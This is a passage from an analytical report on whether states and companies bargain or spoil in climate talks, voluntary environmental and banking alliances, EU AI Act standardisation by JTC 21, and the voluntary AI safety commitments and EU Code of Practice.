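Saudi Arabia's defenders can point out that its economy depends on oil and that a government is supposed to protect its country's income. Climate Action Tracker's *Saudi Arabia* notes that the country's latest climate plan makes its ambition conditional on continued fossil fuel exports. The government also rejects the charge of obstruction, and in a written statement to the International Court of Justice, Saudi Arabia (2024) called its approach to climate change "constructive".

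A country's economic interests explain why it resists an agreement, but not whether it is bargaining or spoiling. A bargainer would accept a strong agreement in return for enough compensation. Saudi Arabia's demands on response measures could be a request for compensation, but then it had little reason to oppose mentions of carbon in a long-term goal, since that goal was the source of the losses it wanted others to cover. Its acceptance of the Antalya text suggests that by 2026 it could live with an agreement that required little of oil producers, and so could seek to dilute the outcome without needing the talks to collapse.

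Another reply is that rich countries do the same things. De Pryck and colleagues write that developed countries, in particular the United States, the EU and Australia, spent years resisting a dedicated place for adaptation in the negotiations. In 2005, the parties moved the subject into a work programme, which led to years of further discussion instead of decisions. Developed countries also called for more studies and stressed that it was uncertain whether climate change had caused a particular harm. Oil exporters have used much the same argument about emission cuts.

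Rich countries have fought over agendas too. At the June 2025 session in Bonn, developed countries opposed a separate item on their legal duty to provide climate finance, arguing that other items already covered it. CSSN's *Climate Obstruction in the UNFCCC* (2025) lists this as "venue shifting", one of 14 obstruction tactics. Another is the "perfectionism trap", in which negotiators debate thousands of possible indicators for adaptation and so make no progress on the goal itself. CSSN warns that what looks like legitimate progress in one context may be obstruction in another, so the list is more useful for spotting tactics than for proving motives.

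Campaigners also blame a wide range of countries. The Climate Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups, gives a mocking "Fossil of the Day" award at each COP. At COP28, Saudi Arabia and the EU both received one, and the United States won the award for the whole conference. These awards are a poor measure of obstruction, because the network picks countries it thinks it can embarrass. But the research behind them is also evidence that oil exporters are not the only spoilers. Small and poor countries are much less able to use obstructive tactics, or to resist them, because they can't staff several meetings at once or bring in a fresh team to negotiate through the night.

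### Joining a programme and doing nothing

A country that wants to stop a UN decision has to object at some point, because the decision passes if no country objects. A company can weaken a voluntary programme's results without objecting or changing the rules, by signing up and then carrying on as before.

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the classic case. Its trade association introduced the programme in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution and safety, but at first there were no explicit penalties for failing to follow them.

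Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made a difference. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. A large pesticide plant will release more than a small paint factory however well its managers behave, so King and Lenox compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. For example, a member's plant might release 130 tonnes a year while similar plants release 100 tonnes each. If the member's plant cuts its releases to 117 tonnes and the others cut theirs to 90, it has reduced its pollution but still releases 30 per cent more than they do.

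King and Lenox found that companies with worse pollution records than others in their type of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly. The figures cover only toxic releases, so members may have done better on accidents or other matters covered by the codes. The study also provides no evidence on whether members tried to wreck the programme, and a polluter that wants the protection of a respected label has reason to preserve it.

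This pattern is a case of adverse selection. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes, covering forest products, textiles and chemical distribution. They linked the problem to weak sanctions, since a credible threat of expulsion made a programme less attractive to heavy polluters. Four programmes in different industries are too few to isolate the effect of expulsion, but the explanation is plausible because a company gains little from a label it expects to lose publicly. The association that runs Responsible Care later required its members to obtain outside certification.

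Members' behaviour can also depend on when they join. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) compared companies that joined early, joined late or stayed out of Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy ran with electricity companies from 1995 to 2000. Each member chose its own steps to limit greenhouse gas emissions.

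Participants as a group did not cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants. But the early joiners, which had faced more political pressure in their states, made real efforts, while the late joiners mostly took part in name only. An average can hide this difference, because a programme appears to have no effect if half its members do 5 per cent better than non-participants and the other half do 5 per cent worse. The late joiners benefited from a reputation that others had built. They did not need to weaken the programme's terms, because the terms already let each company decide how much to do.

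### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Reluctant members have reason to dilute a programme's rules when those rules would otherwise require something of them. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks launched with UN support in April 2021, asked members to set targets for the emissions they finance through lending and investment, in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C and reaching net zero by 2050.

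In 2022, the Financial Times reported that several large US banks were considering leaving the alliance because they feared that stricter criteria from Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign, would expose them to lawsuits. The alliance's umbrella group then stopped requiring its members to meet those criteria. The threat to leave had worked much like a veto, even though the banks had no formal right to one.

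The largest US banks left anyway, starting with Goldman Sachs in December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed by early January 2025. Republican politicians had spent years accusing such alliances of boycotting fossil fuel companies and breaking antitrust law, and Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency. Big Canadian banks soon left too, followed by several Japanese banks in the following months.

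In April 2025, the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. Banks no longer had to align their business with limiting warming to 1.5°C and could aim for the Paris Agreement's broader goal of keeping it "well below" 2°C. The US banks had already left, so their votes could not have weakened the rules. The remaining members had their own reasons to want easier terms, and they may also have hoped to prevent more departures.

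HSBC left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in July 2025, and Barclays and UBS followed in August. The alliance suspended its activities and asked its members whether to replace membership with a set of guidelines. They agreed, and it ceased operations on 3 October. These events don't show that any bank joined to bring the alliance down. The banks that threatened to leave in 2022 helped to weaken its demands, and others may have signed and changed little about their lending, but in the end it was easier to leave than to do either.

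## Have companies slowed or weakened Europe's AI standards?

Several of the world's largest technology companies take part in JTC 21, the committee that writes the harmonised standards for the European Union's AI Act. The standards are late, and some people involved in the work suspect that the companies wanted the delay. A company that sells hiring software in the EU is subject to the Act whether or not it joins JTC 21, so it has more reason to join and argue than a bank had in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose rules a bank could escape by leaving.

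### Ten areas and one finished standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the European Commission asked them for standards in May 2023. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas requested: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements). The standards are for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

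The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, which would have left companies at least a few months to apply them before the first duties for high-risk systems began in August 2026. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and gave providers of these systems two or three years to prepare, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

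JTC 21 missed that target. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow it now have a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's quality management requirements, but not with its other requirements.

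Three other important texts were still drafts, which CEN and CENELEC mark with the prefix "prEN".

| Standard | Subject | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July and cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | National bodies collected comments between May and November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began on 7 May, more than eight months late |
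| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry began on 28 May, more than 15 months late |

The catalogue of iTeh, which sells standards, lists planned publication dates for the last two. The cybersecurity standard is expected in January 2027, according to iTeh's *prEN 18282*, and the other in May 2027, according to iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*. These forecasts date from mid-2026, and both drafts had already missed earlier dates. Germany's comment period on the risk management draft ended on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body. CEN and CENELEC had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

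### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, tried to compile one for *Bias baked in*, a study it published in January 2025. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee and added a few whom other people's posts or online profiles described as members, for a total of 143.

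| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which seemed to have only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it.

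The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. The Commission told it that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If the number was exactly 200 and all 143 people on the list were members, the group had missed 57. Companies and consultancies would then have held 39 per cent of the seats if none of the 57 worked for them, and 68 per cent if all did.

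The list may overstate the consultants' share, because consultants have more to gain than civil servants from mentioning JTC 21 online, where a seat on the committee can help attract clients. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention it.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other participants. It accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Thirteen months later, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission held no official statistics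 on either occasion.

The survey and the campaigners' count can both be accurate, because they may classify consultants differently. If all 24 consultants on the campaigners' list described themselves as independents, corporations would account for only 38 per cent of that list. The two counts also covered different people. The campaigners found members who mentioned JTC 21 online, while the survey relied on members who answered a questionnaire about diversity, which may have appealed most to those who wanted more of it. The survey results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not give the response rate in its reply.

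Neither count measures how much influence each member has. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work there and at most five wrote the standards. Experts usually pay their own travel costs, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, but they can't vote on the drafts.

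National bodies cast those votes, and the evidence about their membership is firmer because a few publish lists. More than half of the French AI committee came from industry and 4 per cent from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Only two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society, although countries in the European Economic Area can pass a standard for the AI Act without the UK's support.

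### One employer, several countries

A company with offices in several countries can join each country's national body and have its employees appointed to JTC 21 from all of them. An expert who asked for anonymity told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries raise their hands together and express very similar opinions. The expert said this looked like consensus, but "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that experts from one company had defended each other's comments while representing different countries.

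Knowing who employs each expert matters because the chair has to judge how widely members share an objection. Seven employees of one company represent a single commercial interest, but they can seem to be speaking independently when meetings identify speakers only by name and country. Consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them. Even the Commission can't look up an expert's employer on the committee's platform, which records only the national body that appointed each person. The IEEE, by contrast, required participants in its 802.20 group to disclose who had asked or paid them to attend.

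The anonymous expert did not identify the company or the proposal, so outsiders can't check whether the seven people changed the outcome or whether most of the room agreed with them anyway. The two accounts are reasonable evidence that companies coordinate across delegations, but they don't show that the coordination weakened any particular text.

Company employees also hold some influential positions. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed on, but they can still affect how others receive it. One expert said a delegate can "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object".

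Large companies do not lead all of the standards work, however. By February 2026, Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded organisations, led the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) led the task group on inclusiveness.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working documents public. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September and sent the Commission questions about how it monitored the standards work (Anjinho, 2025).

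The Commission defended the existing rules, arguing that drafts have no legal effect until it cites them and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, saying those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs.

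The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2024 that the public interest in access to finished harmonised standards overrides such objections. The court had not decided whether this also applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

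Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

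The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private companies, so the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct. The decision therefore does not settle whether any company tried to weaken or delay the standards.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented attempt to influence JTC 21 concerned quality management. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for developing, testing and monitoring their products. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. An expert who worked on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory about "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use that standard for Article 17.

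Companies had a commercial reason to want this, because a company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 worldwide could have gained the presumption of conformity without setting up a separate system for Europe. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard for the international committee also became JTC 21's editor on the subject.

ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act well. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, explained that the standard covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act covers products. The word "risk" also has different meanings in the two texts. In the standard it means risk to the organisation, according to the Commission, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

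Suppose Halden discovers that its hiring software unfairly rejects 500 people a year. It expects their complaints to cost €50,000 and a fix to cost €300,000. If Halden considers only the risk to itself, it may leave the fault unfixed to save €250,000. If it has to assess the risk to applicants, that saving does not reduce the harm to those 500 people. The expert on both committees said that the ISO/IEC definition of risk would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". Adopting it could have weakened every requirement about risk without anyone deleting a clause, much as a narrow definition of "tracking" could have made the Do Not Track standard ineffective.

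According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that the international standard did not completely match the Act. The Commission later ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. JTC 21's experts agreed to start their own project and go through the text line by line, following the international standard only where it fitted. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the dispute had delayed the start of this work by more than a year. The public enquiry on the new draft opened on 30 October 2025.

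It is hard to say which side caused that delay. The supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 were proposing a finished text, so the committee could have moved quickly if everyone else had accepted it. Opponents spent the time resisting a weak standard, as happened at the Katowice climate conference. But accepting the text would probably have achieved little, since the Commission would not have cited it. If the supporters kept pushing after the AI Office's warning, it would be more plausible that they wanted delay for its own sake, but no public record shows how long they persisted.

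The dispute also can't be the main reason the other standards are late. The quality management standard was finished first, even though work on it reportedly lost a year. The cybersecurity and logging drafts took longer, although the dispute may have used up time that experts could have spent on them.

### Did the companies get weaker standards?

The companies that wanted to keep the ISO/IEC definition of risk seem to have lost. The risk management draft applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), a notice from Finland's standards body, SFS. DIN adds in a separate project notice that the draft is not meant for managing risks that organisations face. The quality management standard is finished, and the consumer group ANEC said in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts had contributed to it from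 the beginning and had argued for clear requirements.

Another part of the risk management draft looks more favourable to companies. According to DIN, it requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Halden could therefore choose its own limit for errors, provided that it justified the criteria behind that limit. This resembles the hypothetical committee, where Halden's engineer got a fixed limit removed from the text.

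There are good reasons for leaving the limit out, though. The AI Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", and one standard has to cover systems as different as hiring software and power grid controls. Hallensleben said that standards bodies tend to specify a process rather than an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Outsiders would need to compare successive drafts to find out whether companies had removed a stricter rule, but CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part.

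Companies may have had more effect before JTC 21 began drafting. By the autumn of 2024, more than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those texts had a named editor, and six of the editors represented companies. The expert active on both committees said that lobbying had kept many ISO/IEC provisions as recommendations rather than requirements. Only requirements help to give a presumption of conformity in Europe, so JTC 21 had to add its own and reach consensus on them. A company's work in another committee, possibly years earlier and without the AI Act in mind, could thus make a strict European standard harder to write.

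### Ordinary reasons for delay

JTC 21 would probably have been late even if every company had cooperated. Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, a tight timetable, the standards bodies' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus.

The subject was also new. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell have observed that the AI Act is the first EU law for which companies will use harmonised standards to show that they respect fundamental rights. Engineers have long tested whether toys catch fire, but they have no comparable test for whether hiring software treats people fairly, partly because people disagree about what fairness requires.

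The experts began work before the law was final. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the Act did not come into force until August 2024. For much of that time, lawmakers could still change the requirements that the standards had to cover. In 2025, the Commission replaced its request with an amended one to match the final law.

The Commission's checks also took time. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. JTC 21 finished the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). Finland's comment period did not open until May 2026. Some of those five months may have gone into revisions or administration, but an extra review is unlikely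 to have sped up the process. Commission review does protect the standards from being weakened, since the Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001.

Nobody has measured how much of the delay each cause explains, and JTC 21 has no comparison group like the one Simcoe used for internet standards. Simcoe linked ordinary commercial rivalry to almost eight months of extra delay in those standards, so JTC 21's delays of eight and 15 months are not strong evidence of sabotage.

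### What the delay achieved

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains that the rules would apply only once companies had the tools they needed to comply, including harmonised standards. The lack of standards was therefore a stated reason for the postponement, though the Commission also wanted to simplify the law and have other kinds of support ready.

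The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set fixed dates instead. Standalone high-risk systems in areas such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned, according to Jordan Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The remaining high-risk rules apply from August 2028, after a one-year delay. The postponement did not remove the duties on risk management, data or human oversight. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system still took effect in August 2026.

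If the Act's duties cost Halden €2 million a month, as the standard did in the earlier example, a 16-month postponement saves it €32 million. A company might want delay for a saving that large, but every provider of a similar system benefits too, so the saving isn't evidence of who caused the delay.

Late standards hurt some companies. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. Until those standards are published, a start-up without a large legal department may find it expensive to work out what the law requires, and a company that has already prepared for the rules gets no advantage over rivals that haven't.

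Fixed dates change the incentive to delay standards. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that delayed a standard could have postponed its own duties until a backstop date. Now the duties begin in December 2027 even if the standards are missing, so further delay would help a company only if lawmakers postponed the rules again. A company might reasonably hope for that, because lawmakers have already done so once. The Commission's statement to the Ombudsman, that it had no plans at that stage to write common specifications as a substitute for the standards, strengthens that hope.

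### Influence, delay and intent

Large companies have influence over Europe's AI standards. They can afford to send several experts, they take part in the national committees that decide how to vote, and they helped write the international texts that JTC 21 started from. Their influence has limits, since the Commission and other members defeated the best-known attempt to use it. It is not known whether companies weakened other parts of the standards, because the earlier drafts are confidential.

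The delay to the standards is just as clear, and it helped persuade the Commission to postpone the AI Act. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 caused the only part of the delay that anyone has publicly traced to pressure from companies. Even there, the estimate of a year's delay comes from a campaign group's interviews, and the companies' opponents in the dispute were defending the purpose of the Act.

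The evidence of intent is much weaker. Some interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies might be deliberately causing delays to keep the work at ISO and IEC. Nobody has produced an admission like Allied Tube's or internal documents like the NSA's. The push for ISO/IEC 42001 looks more like bargaining, because a company that wanted no standard would have had little reason to promote one that was ready to use. The same companies' conduct after the committee agreed to write its own text would be more revealing. If they helped to finish it, they were probably bargaining, but if they kept finding new objections, the interviewees' suspicion would be much easier to believe. The minutes might settle the question, but JTC 21 does not publish them.

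## Did companies weaken the voluntary safety commitments they signed?

Unlike the AI Act, a voluntary commitment applies only to companies that choose to sign it. A signatory that does less than expected may be a spoiler, but it may also have broken a clear promise for other reasons, or the promise may have required little to begin with.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The commitments carried no penalties and were to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

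The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could therefore have signed it and still released several new models that it didn't cover. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one. This made the commitments stricter for companies that were behind, so the newcomers did not weaken this part of the text.

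Much of the wording in the White House's three-page document was too vague to check. For instance, companies would "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to protecting children, but the document did not define what would count as doing so. It also set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent). The whole team settled the rest and named the commitments' vague wording as a main source of disagreement.

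The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, or four. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero, three met two of the three indicators and the other two met one. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, which doesn't fit those counts.)

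A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. A company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its weights, since the details could help a thief. Companies have much less reason to keep quiet about rewards for outsiders who find flaws, because such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and each probably has no such scheme, which is the study's best evidence that some signatories broke a promise.

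The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on marking AI-made audio and images, partly because many made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group, whether or not they told it anything about risks.

The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the September group 44.6 per cent. This gap resembles the pattern among late joiners in the Climate Challenge programme, but the size of a company, or how advanced its models are, may explain it better than when the company signed. Six of the first seven also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7 per cent, below the September group's average.

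Nothing in these results suggests that a company signed in order to weaken the commitments. The main problem was that the wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had broken them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would prove that a company had kept them.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These center on safety frameworks, in which each company explains how it will assess and control severe risks from its models. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but judging whether it is strict enough is much harder because each company writes its own.

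A reluctant company therefore has little reason to weaken the common text, since it can promise less in its own framework without affecting anyone else's. Guidance on how to write these frameworks is a more likely target, because weak guidance could lower what every company treats as normal. The Frontier Model Forum publishes such guidance in consultation with its members, which are AI developers. There is no evidence that the members have used it to lower expectations, and in the study of the White House commitments, the Forum's six members had the six highest scores.

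### Who wrote the EU Code of Practice?

The EU's Code of Practice covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The AI Act's duties for companies that provide these models took effect on 2 August 2025. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) describes the Code as a detailed guide to meeting those duties. The Code has three parts, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

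Signing is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that following the Code does not give a company legal certainty. But a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it meets the Act, which takes more work. The same is true of a company that doesn't follow a harmonised standard. Companies therefore had more reason to fight over the Code's wording than over the wording of the White House commitments.

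The Commission appointed 13 experts to chair the working groups and write the drafts, starting in September 2024. Nearly 400 organisations took part, but the companies that provide the models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. It found that 15 of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic.

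The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops. Sources said these organisations did not receive the minutes either, despite a promise to distribute them. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

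There was a case for giving the providers separate meetings, because they knew the most about their models and the chairs needed to find out which tests were practical. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to involve civil society at all. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. The others did outnumber developers, but 350 organisations that mostly listen may have less influence than a few dozen that talk to the drafters directly.

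Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend.

The campaigners also questioned the independence of the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers. The Centre for European Policy Studies had large technology companies as paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. The consultants could have affected which comments the chairs noticed, but nobody has shown that they left any out. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that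 such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the firms. In June 2025, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

### What changed between the second and third drafts?

The chairs published the second draft in December 2024 and the third about three months later. Corporate Europe Observatory compared them and found that several requirements were weaker in the third.

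| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk, which providers must assess | One of the other risks for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets obtained from third parties | Providers carry out "copyright due diligence" | Providers make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
| Copyright infringement by users | A ban on infringing uses of the model | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

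Under the third draft, a provider had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Suppose Halden builds its hiring software on a general-purpose model that rates older applicants lower. The second draft would have required the model's provider to check for large-scale discrimination. Under the third, the provider could argue that a much less capable model would have the same bias, so the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities, and Halden would then have to find the problem itself.

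Google and Microsoft had both used identical wording to ask for this change in papers they sent to EU governments, so they must have coordinated or copied from the same source. A written request followed by a matching change is better evidence of influence than anything outsiders have seen from JTC 21.

The companies had a legal argument, so the chairs did not necessarily give in to pressure. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A chair could have decided that biased ratings, however harmful, did not meet that definition. Civil society groups replied that the change would leave out serious violations of fundamental rights, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" in a letter to the Commission.

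The copyright changes also match what companies asked for. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised the second draft and proposed making due diligence subject to "reasonable efforts". The third draft used the same phrase. The phrase is common in contracts, so the chairs may not have taken it from this paper, but it changes the obligation considerably. Due diligence obliges a provider to investigate where a dataset came from, whereas a provider that asks the seller and gets a vague answer might still claim to have made a reasonable effort.

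Google and Microsoft argued that the earlier copyright wording would reverse the burden of proof by making them show that they had complied. Writers' groups thought the softer version unfairly put the burden on authors, who would have to prove, without access to the training data, that a company had used their books.

These examples are good evidence of dilution on two important subjects, but weaker evidence about the Code as a whole, because the campaigners chose provisions that supported their case. A second draft is also only a proposal, and this one may have included requirements that the law could not support. Microsoft, Google and Meta argued that the requirements went beyond the AI Act.

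The drafting also ran late. The third draft was due on 17 February 2025 but took almost a month longer. In PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, blamed industry pressure. The Act's deadline for the Code was 2 May, but the Commission did not publish the final version until 10 July.

Companies had little to gain from this delay, because their duties began on 2 August whether or not the Code was ready. On the day the Code came out, the trade association CCIA Europe complained in its statement *AI Act* (2025) of "months of major delays and missed deadlines" and said that the Code still placed a disproportionate burden on providers. The industry evidently did not get everything it wanted, although a trade association might have said the same about a much weaker text.

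### Meta's refusal and xAI's single chapter

A company that could refuse to sign had an advantage over other participants. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the largest developers, and that the drafters would therefore give them "enough to get them to sign". Civil society groups could not make a comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but others stayed because they feared that the text would get even weaker without them.

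Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that officials created this problem by treating signatures as the measure of success. They write that the Commission gave a few leading US companies exclusive access to the latest text towards the end. Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati thought that it had more leverage than it was using. The Commission could have adopted the Code, even in a stricter form, without the companies' signatures. The companies' threat to stay out resembled the one US banks used against the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which, unlike the Commission, had no law to fall back on.

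Meta was on the list for the provider workshops, and in a confidential paper it called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Accounts differ on whether it refused outright to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes. The difference matters because only a conditional refusal leaves room to bargain and so gives the drafters a reason to make concessions.

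A day after the final Code came out, Meta and Google said they still needed to study it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Meta then refused to sign. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta's conduct is consistent with that of a spoiler, but also with that of an honest bargainer that didn't get enough. It took part in the process, objected to the text, and stayed out even after the chairs softened some of the provisions that companies disliked. The industry's complaints about the final text suggest that important demands remained unmet. Meta's refusal didn't stop the Code or release Meta from the AI Act. It left Meta to prove compliance some other way, which is harder, and that is an odd result for a company to seek if it only wanted to obstruct.

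xAI's choice is easier to interpret. It accepted one set of promises and openly declined the others, although it too still has to meet the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Anyone can see what xAI did and did not promise, which is not true of a company that signs everything and does little.

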